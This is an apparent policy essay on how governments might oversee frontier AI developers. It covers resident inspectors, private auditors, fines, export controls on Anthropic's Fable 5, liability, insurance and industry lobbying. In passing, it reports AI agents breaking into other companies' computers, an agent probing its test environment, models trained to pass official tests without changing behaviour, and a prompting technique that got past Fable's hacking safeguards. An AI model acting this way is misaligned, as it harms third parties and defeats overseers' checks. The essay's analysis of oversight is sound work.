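The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has placed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. They can enter the plant freely, watch the operators at work and read internal reports of faults. Specialists also visit to examine particular systems. The commission moves residents to other plants after several years so that they do not grow too close to one operator.

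Even so, the NRC missed a serious fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water at that spot. The lining held, and nobody was hurt.

Inspectors had been at the plant throughout. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the corrosion. Some NRC inspectors had known about deposits of boric acid on the lid but had not realised what they meant. The operator had also given the NRC inaccurate and incomplete information. The NRC had known since 2001 that plants of this type could develop cracks and leaks, but it let Davis-Besse postpone an inspection by several weeks. The NRC's inspector general found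 that concern about the cost to the operator had strongly influenced that decision.

The failure shows that access alone may not be enough. A resident inspector at an AI company could likewise see an agent probing the limits of its test environment and mistake this for a harmless software glitch. AI inspectors would also have to keep up with frontier developers that may replace their main model several times a year, whereas reactors of one design behave much alike for decades. Engineers know how acid damages steel, but nobody has a comparable theory of what makes models misbehave. However, software leaves more complete records than a corroding reactor lid if the company keeps them, and an inspector can rerun a suspicious task a thousand times at little risk.

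Davis-Besse suggests that resident inspectors need specialists to call on, and superiors who will act on their worries before there is proof. It does not show that resident inspectors are useless, since we cannot tell from it how many faults they caught elsewhere or how many operators took more care because of them.

### Licensed private auditors

Governments with too few inspectors can require companies to hire private ones. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would have CAISI license private "independent verification organizations". Every frontier developer with more than $500m in annual revenue would have to retain one. The first audit would be due within a year of the law's passage, with another every six months.

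The auditor could demand unredacted records and access to systems and staff. A company could impose security rules to protect its secrets, but the auditor would have to tell CAISI about any significant limit on what it could examine. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the auditor would have seven days to report it. CAISI could order an extra audit, for example after an incident.

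Under the White House Accord, an auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended. The draft would also have auditors judge whether the company's safety framework is adequate, which would close the largest loophole in the Accord. But the draft defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard would allow a very profitable and useful model to carry a very large risk, even if an inexpensive safeguard would remove most of it. The standard also ignores smaller harms. Evading a developer's control counts only if it could do harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, so an auditor could approve a company whose agents regularly entered other firms' computers without permission.

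The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) argues that private auditors are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same innovative methods as the developers. Auditors could hire faster and pay more, but whether they would inspect developers more thoroughly depends on what they would earn by doing so. Transformer also notes that the draft would not force developers to carry out an auditor's recommendations, so developers might ignore even a diligent auditor's advice.

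### How an audit market can reward leniency

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to study how auditors respond to different payments. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good methods, which cost more than it can recover in fees. Only auditors with good methods catch unsafe companies, and even they miss some. Each company sees how good its auditor is and then decides whether to develop AI safely. Auditors and companies gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most.

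Without government help, poor auditing outcompetes good auditing because it is cheaper. A flat payment to every auditor doesn't change this, since poor auditors collect it too. Paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch can also fail, because companies behave well when they expect a good auditor. The auditor then catches nobody and earns no reward to cover what it spent. Once good auditors leave the market, companies can go back to cutting corners.

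Suppose, for illustration, that good audit methods cost an extra $1m per audit and detect 60% of unsafe companies, and that the government pays auditors $4m for each unsafe company they catch. If a company stays unsafe, an auditor using these methods earns $1.4m on average after costs. If the audit leads the company to become safe, the auditor gets no reward and loses $1m.

Bova and colleagues propose instead that every auditor be paid unless evidence shows that it missed something it should have caught. With the same figures, a good auditor of a company that behaves safely earns $4m less the $1m cost, or $3m. A poor auditor saves the $1m but loses the $4m whenever the government exposes a miss. Good auditing therefore pays better if the government exposes more than a quarter of the misses. To expose them, the government has to re-examine some companies or models itself, so it still needs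 its own experts even if it hires private auditors.

The model may understate the danger of leniency because it matches companies with auditors instead of letting them choose. The draft act, like the Accord, would let developers choose their auditors. The auditors would need a licence, but lenient ones could still win more contracts. CAISI could reduce auditors' incentive to be lenient by assigning them to developers, or by collecting the fees from developers and paying the auditors itself.

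Other parts of the draft would strengthen auditors' incentives to be careful in one way and weaken them in another. CAISI would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out not to meet the standard, which resembles the penalty that Bova and colleagues recommend. But the draft would also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection makes sense, because few firms would audit a frontier developer if one mistake could bankrupt them. But with protection this broad, the draft would have to rely mainly on the threat of losing the licence to keep auditors careful, and CAISI would have to find their mistakes before they led to a catastrophe.

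Bova and colleagues also find that stronger auditing can slow companies needlessly when the technology is not very dangerous, although in their model private auditors balance speed and safety better than direct government regulation does. Their main results assume 50 AI companies, and rewarding auditors improves safety less when the market is concentrated in about ten. The frontier market is smaller still, and an auditor with six possible clients has a strong financial reason not to offend any of them.

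## Attaching consequences to what is found

A thorough audit changes little if the developer can ignore it. A government can respond to a bad finding in many ways, from publishing it to banning the product, but it needs the legal power to do so before it finds the problem. In 2026 the European Union had such powers but used them slowly. The United States had few powers that Congress had written for AI, so it improvised.

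### From publicity to prohibition

The table lists seven responses, from weakest to strongest, and who could use them in December 2026.

| Response | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the finding | CAISI, though officials told it to stop in June | The Commission | UK AISI |
| Advise the developer | CAISI | The Commission's AI Office | UK AISI |
| Require a fix | No federal AI regulator; states can ask a court | The Commission | UK AISI cannot |
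| Fine | California's attorney general, and New York's from January 2027 | The Commission | Existing regulators in their own fields, such as data protection |
| Delay or withdraw a model | The Commerce Department, through export controls on disputed legal grounds | The Commission | UK AISI cannot |
| License releases | Nobody; the June executive order rules it out | Nobody, for general-purpose models | Nobody |
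| Prohibit | Congress, by passing a law | EU law already bans some uses of AI | Parliament, by passing a law |

Testers can publish their findings and advise developers with little effort, as soon as they finish testing. Publicity lets customers avoid a bad product, and advice can help a willing developer repair a fault quickly, as with ChatGPT Agent. But a developer may ignore advice about a fault that harms only third parties, and Transformer points out that no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

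An order to fix a fault deals with it directly and lets customers keep using the product. But officials must be able to tell whether the repair worked, and a developer could train its model to pass the officials' test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. With a fine, officials don't have to prescribe a repair, since the company can choose the cheapest way to comply, but the fine usually comes after the harm.

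Delaying a release prevents harm while officials check the facts, but it also deprives every user of the product and helps the developer's rivals. If a model would earn $10m a day, a 30-day delay costs its developer $300m in sales, even if the delay turns out to be a mistake. Withdrawing a model after release does little once anyone can download its weights.

Under a licensing system, the developer has to show that its model is acceptable before releasing it. Drug regulators work this way, and it means officials don't have to prove danger in a hurry. But granting a licence takes time and skilled staff, and large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. Requiring a licence for release would also not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing.

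The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. A ban makes most sense for a disaster so large that no company could pay for the damage afterwards. Defining what to ban is difficult, and the magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Officials would still have to detect violations and deal with the everyday misbehaviour of weaker models.

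### Europe's first steps

The EU's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can order a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This fixes the problem sooner than a long dispute over guilt would, but the developer may offer less than the Commission could have ordered.

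The European Commission describes informal technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", but its AI Office has also begun sending formal requests for information. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026) dates them to 1 September in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, and reports more than 30 recipients.

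On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told a journalist who asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October, Euronews was calling the incidents the first enforcement test of the EU's AI law (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In late November, four months after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

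That pace may be reasonable for a fine, which a court could overturn if the evidence was weak. It would be much too slow if an agent were still breaking into other companies' computers.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a developer $300m, and that the government detects half of all skipped tests. The company then has an even chance of paying the fine, so on average it pays half. The fine must exceed $600m before skipping the test stops being profitable. In general, a fine deters only if

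fine > saving from the violation ÷ chance of detection.

The fine would have to exceed $3bn if officials caught one skipped test in ten, but $334m would be enough if they caught nine in ten. A government that spends more on inspectors can therefore set lower fines, which is useful because courts are reluctant to approve enormous penalties and small companies cannot pay them.

The fine could also be smaller if a company that was caught still had to run the test at the original cost. It would then lose the $300m saving as well as paying the fine, so any fine above $300m would deter it. But much of the saving may come from reaching the market early, and the company would keep that part even if it ran the test later.

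The maximum fines differ widely. California's SB 53 allows up to $1m per violation, and New York's law will allow up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. In the EU, the limit is €15m or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

| | Maximum for a first violation, $2bn turnover | Maximum for a first violation, $40bn turnover | Largest saving the higher fine would deter at 50% detection |
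|---|---:|---:|---:|
| California | $1m | $1m | $0.5m |
| New York | $1m | $1m | $0.5m |
| EU | $60m | $1.2bn | $600m |

Only the EU's maximum fine could deter a developer from skipping the $300m test, and only if the developer's turnover exceeded $20bn. A California prosecutor would have to prove 600 violations to reach $600m, and a New York prosecutor would have to prove 201 to exceed it. The state fines may still persuade a company to file a report on time, because filing is cheap and a public penalty is embarrassing, but they are far too small to make expensive prevention financially worthwhile.

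California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. This gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also gives developers an incentive to make vague promises, which are harder to break. A minimum standard for the frameworks would reduce that incentive.

Daily penalties are another way to raise the total. A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. At the maximum rate, the penalty for a single violation would take 2,400 days, more than six years, to reach $600m. Daily penalties work better against a company that refuses to repair a known fault, because the total grows until the company repairs it.

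Officials also need enough time to find violations. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft EU rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years. A long limit helps when the evidence is buried in old logs, but it leaves companies uncertain for longer.

### Washington switches off a model

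On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

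On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either version. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

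The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the technique was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique revealed only minor flaws. It later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could write the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder an attacker. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but officials could have repeated its test before sending the letter.

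The dispute was about misuse rather than misbehaviour. It still shows how officials might stop a dangerous agent, because they would need the same power to switch off a model in either case.

The restrictions did not last long. On 26 June, Commerce allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

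Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but which interrupts ordinary users' harmless programming work more often than the old one did. The government got a repair in under three weeks, although the fault may have been minor.

### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such letters take effect immediately and need no public consultation. The department has sent them fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

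Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and lawyers found parts of it odd. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

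The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the weights. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that potential access to a technology does not amount to receiving it. The government could reply that a foreign developer can obtain much of the technology by training its own model on enough of the answers. But the rules already exempt a similar case, in which foreigners in the United States receive finished software that they could, with effort, take apart to recover its code.

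Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered the government's authority plausible. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with much less to decide.

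Even a lawful export control would be an awkward tool for overseeing AI. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that such controls work only where officials can track goods at physical chokepoints. Export controls are also meant to keep technology from foreigners, but an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whatever its user's nationality. The June letter excluded Anthropic's foreign staff, which may have kept some of the people best able to repair the model from working on it.

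### A request that was hard to refuse

While Fable was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model's abilities resembled those of Mythos.

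OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, says that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a stronger government role, reporting that customers first needed the government's clearance. *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, from Tom's Hardware, cites sources who said that Lutnick had warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release the model publicly without prior approval.

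After further tests by CAISI, OpenAI announced that it would release the model publicly on 9 July. Axios reported that the administration had given the release a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that companies alone decide when to release their models and that the June order bars compulsory licensing. Officially, OpenAI had waited two weeks voluntarily, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's best model off the market, and a company in that position might reasonably treat a request as an order. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the letter to Anthropic as "effectively creating a licensing regime".

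The government's defenders can say that it acted within days of learning of a possible danger, while a formal process might have taken months. Speed is valuable in an emergency, but neither company could look up what level of danger would trigger a restriction, what evidence would end it, or who would hear an appeal. The public could not tell whether the government was treating the companies alike. Rozenshtein notes that the administration reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on comparable models, and was already in a separate legal fight with Anthropic.

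Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Congress could create such a process without losing much speed. For example, officials could suspend a model immediately, but would have to give the developer their evidence within two days and publish a summary within a week. The suspension would end after 14 days unless an independent panel renewed it, and the developer could appeal to a court. Officials would also have to treat all developers the same way when the evidence is the same.

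The law would also need a way to measure severity. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale for techniques that defeat a model's safeguards. Each technique is scored on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same thing. Officials could adopt a similar scale for misbehaviour, based on what an agent did and how hard it was to stop, but they should not let the companies alone set the threshold.

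### Making developers pay for harm

Lawmakers can also change what a developer owes the people its AI harms, so that officials do not have to anticipate every fault. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued for this in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*.

Weil starts from the weakness of negligence law. A victim must usually prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts tend to interpret this narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the journey was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew they were not good enough.

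He therefore wants courts to apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Suppose a new monitoring system would cost a developer $50m and prevent $80m of expected harm to outsiders, but no other company uses it yet. Under negligence law, a court might not find the developer at fault for going without it. Under strict liability, the developer would save $30m on average by buying it. The developer knows more about its models than a regulator does, and strict liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

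A common objection is that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it would do so only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when society should want more caution. This reply is good if customers pay for all the benefits, but weaker if an AI system also helps many people who never pay for it, because the developer would then be liable for all the harm but paid for only part of the benefit. Victims would also still have to prove which system hurt them under strict liability.

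The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. A Rhode Island bill from the same year proposed a form of strict liability for harm to people who were not using the AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot go ahead, and the parties later settled.

The EU's revised product liability rules go further for some victims. They treat software as a product and are due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. The rules compensate only individuals, so they would not help a company such as Hugging Face.

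### Damages for near misses

Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it owns, so it does little to deter the largest disasters. Weil proposes that courts also award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a small accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer serious side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries and for the risk that a more cunning system with the same fault would have waited until it could do far more harm.

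The damages needed for each near miss depend on how many near misses happen for each disaster. In the earlier example, an $800bn company risks a $5tn disaster. If there are 100 near misses for every such disaster, damages of $50bn for each near miss would make the company face the whole expected loss, and it could pay them. If there are only five, the damages for each would have to be $1tn, which is more than the company is worth. Weil acknowledges this limit and thinks governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do medicines, if near misses turn out to be rare.

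American constitutional law is a further obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $2m of harm, that guideline would suggest at most about $18m in punitive damages, not $50bn. Courts can give some weight to harm that nearly happened, but in 2007 the Court barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

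Damages for near misses could also discourage developers from searching their logs for escaped agents, or from reporting those they find. Lawmakers could reduce the damages for companies that report promptly and increase them for companies that conceal an incident.

Weil admits other gaps in his approach. Developers would still spend too little on safety research that benefits the whole industry, because their rivals would benefit from it too. A company that publishes its methods may also cause others to race, and nobody could sue it for a rival's accident. Damages would also do little to deter a government that built its own dangerous systems.

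### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance could pay victims even if the developer went bankrupt. It could also improve safety, because an insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. But the insurer needs to estimate the risk, and Weil expects this to require better evaluations than currently exist.

Insurers are wary of AI partly because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 0.1% chance of losing $1m because of an AI agent. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims, worth $10m. If every business uses the same model and one fault hits them all, there is a 0.1% chance of 10,000 claims, worth $10bn. The average loss is $10m in both cases, but only the shared fault could bankrupt the insurer.

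The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Some specialist cover exists, such as the policies for losses from faulty chatbots that insurers at the Lloyd's of London market began offering businesses in 2025 through a start-up called Armilla.

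Cover for the developers themselves appears small compared with the possible harm. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources disputed the figure. That would pay for 0.6% of the $50bn accident in the earlier example. If a law required more cover than insurers would sell, it would in effect ban the product. A legislature could start with an amount insurers will provide and raise it as they learn more, but in the meantime it would need other protection against the largest losses.

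Another option is a safe harbour, which protects developers from some lawsuits if they pass an approved audit. An early version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed this for developers certified by a licensed private body. Companies would have a reason to pay for an audit and would know what legal standard they had to meet. But a company with complete protection would have little financial reason to look for dangers the auditor had missed. A safer compromise would protect audited companies from punitive damages but still make them compensate their victims. They would lose even that protection if they had misled the auditor.

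### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Lawmakers must also decide which company a rule should bind. One reason to regulate the businesses that put AI in front of the public, such as hospitals or banks, is that they know how people will use it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a rule on these businesses can reduce safety if it is too weak.

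In their model, a developer first decides how much to invest in the safety and performance of a general-purpose AI model. A business then adapts it for a particular use and can further improve its safety and performance. The two share the revenue from the finished product. A regulator announces in advance a minimum level of safety for the developer's AI model, the finished product or both, and penalises anyone who falls short.

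A simple version shows how the rule backfires. Suppose the developer adds *x* units of safety and the business adds *y*. Customers pay one unit of money for each unit of safety, and the companies split this equally. Each company's cost is the square of what it adds, so the developer earns

(*x* + *y*)/2 − *x*²

from safety, and the business earns (*x* + *y*)/2 − *y*². Without a rule, each does best by adding 0.25, and the product's safety is 0.5.

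Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already exceeds. The developer realises that if it adds nothing, the business will have to add the full 0.4. The developer then earns 0.20 from safety instead of about 0.19, because it still gets half the revenue and pays none of the cost. The business earns only 0.04, but that is better than leaving the market. The rule was meant to protect safety, but it lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

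| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Business adds | Total safety | Developer earns | Business earns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the finished product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the finished product | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.40 for the developer's model | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 for the model and 1.00 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

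A stricter rule for the finished product raises safety, to 0.6 in the example, but the business loses money on safety and will stay only if it earns enough from the product's performance. In the model, a rule that binds only the developer never backfires. With suitable rules for both, the product is twice as safe as before and both companies earn more. Neither would have invested that much alone, because the other would have collected half the benefit without sharing the cost. Rules for both can still backfire if the developer's minimum is very low.

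Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire whenever costs follow this kind of squared pattern and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. The proof also assumes that customers pay for safety, that the business can supply whatever the developer leaves out, and that the developer knows the rule before it invests. The last assumption is realistic, but the other two hold less often, because customers may not pay to protect strangers and a business cannot retrain the model as thoroughly as its developer can. If the business cannot make up the difference, it may have to abandon the product, which would give the developer a reason to keep investing.

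The model also treats safety as a single quantity that everyone can measure. In practice, officials might not notice that a developer had cut back on safety, especially if the finished product still met the standard. Before setting a minimum safety standard for businesses that use AI, officials should therefore find out how safe existing products are and set the minimum above that level. They should also place a duty on the developer.

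## Why the large companies have not accepted binding oversight

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House Accord, accepting that its terms may eventually become law. They must already obey some rules in California and Europe. But most have been much less willing to support a law that would let officials inspect them closely, stop a release, or impose a fine large enough to change their plans.

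### Comparing statements with actions

A company risks little by saying it supports regulation before anyone has written a bill. Officials can learn more from whether the company endorsed a specific bill before its passage was certain, which amendments it wanted, and which politicians its executives spent money to elect or defeat.

The phrase "one federal standard" is especially ambiguous. A company can use it whether it wants Congress to copy California's law or wants no rules at all. Officials can find out which by asking the company whether state laws should stay in force until Congress passes a replacement at least as strict.

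Opposition to a bill may also be reasonable, because some bills are badly drafted. A company that objects to a vague definition and offers a clearer one is still helping to write a binding rule. If it objects to every version, it probably opposes the binding rule itself.

OpenAI expressed support for New York's RAISE Act when the governor signed it in December 2025. By then, a political fund financed partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already named Alex Bores, a co-author of the law, as a target. Brockman gave the money personally, and OpenAI may not share his politics. But a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a similar bill would probably give more weight to the fund than to the company's statement.

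### What the five companies have backed

OpenAI's position on approval before release has changed the most. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that the government should license powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". In March 2025 OpenAI proposed relief from state laws for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. That August it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined the European code of practice or agreed to federal testing. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, called for common measurements and incident reporting under American leadership.

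Anthropic has done the most to support binding rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025, and the company endorsed SB 53 that September, before California's governor signed it. However, SB 53 mostly required Anthropic to publish documents of a kind it was already publishing, so endorsing it committed the company to little that was new. Anthropic later said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, which would restrict the company much more if Congress acted on it.

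Google told the White House in March 2025 that federal law should override state rules on frontier models. It also objected to broad disclosure duties and to holding developers responsible for what users do with their models. In June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were pressing senators to pass the ten-year ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Google signed the European code in July but warned that Europe's rules could slow AI development and expose trade secrets.

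Meta refused to sign that code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The company reported about $26m of federal lobbying in 2025, on all subjects, and has also set up its own election committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists two of them as dormant, one with $45m and another, for California, with $20m. It counts only $1.9m of spending by Meta's committees, which were active in Texas and Illinois. Unspent money can still influence legislators who know about it.

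xAI has a mixed record. Its founder, Elon Musk, supported a stricter California safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. In July 2025 the company signed only the safety and security chapter of the European code and called other parts harmful to innovation. In December it sued to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Musk also spends heavily on elections, and Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, reports that his candidate in Texas lost. His political interests extend well beyond AI, so that spending is poor evidence of what xAI wants from regulators.

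### Leading the Future and Public First

Much of the industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Of the two dominant rival networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The table's figures come from Citation Needed's profiles *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

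| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25m each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25m together | Anthropic, $20m to the parent non-profit; Anthropic staff, about $3.2m |
| Election spending | $37.6m across 50 races | $23.3m across 14 races |
| Share supporting or opposing Democrats | 50% | 67% |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2m against him | $13.2m for him |

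Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups. The Anthropic staff include Amodei, who gave $1m. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its donations on elections, but the donations can still free up the non-profit's other money for that purpose.

All AI super PACs spent a total of $79m across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Some published totals are much higher because they count donations rather than spending. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) puts gifts from AI developers and a few wealthy individuals at more than $180m, including money for groups that need not name their donors. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that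 Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced more than $140m by April. The official filings may also be hard to follow. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a finding that the network sent more than $30m through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

The two networks spent $50.7m on primaries, including $21.3m on Bores's race for a seat in New York City. Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and had not promised lighter rules. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

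After that, the networks avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future spent the most on such a race in South Carolina, where its committees spent about $5m supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Democrats won control of Congress. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

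White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by the AI and cryptocurrency industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But her later analysis attributes $170m of their combined spending to cryptocurrency groups, so the result mostly reflects that industry's choices. The advertisements also often avoided AI policy. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future backed both men. A win or loss for either man would therefore reveal little about voters' views on AI oversight.

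The funds may still have influenced legislators who were not on the ballot. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules as one of the funds' aims. A state legislator who saw $8m spent against Bores might quietly drop a bill, and this effect would not show up in election results.

### The reasons for resisting

Companies fear that a careful developer will lose ground to a hasty one, and they have loosened their own promises for that reason. This is a weak argument against a law that binds all of them. The argument is stronger when the rivals are foreign, because an American law may not reach a Chinese developer. OpenAI made that argument in 2025 when it asked for relief from state laws. Its strength depends on how much the rule would slow a company down. Having to report an escaped agent within 72 hours would hardly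 threaten a company's lead over Chinese developers, but a six-month pause might.

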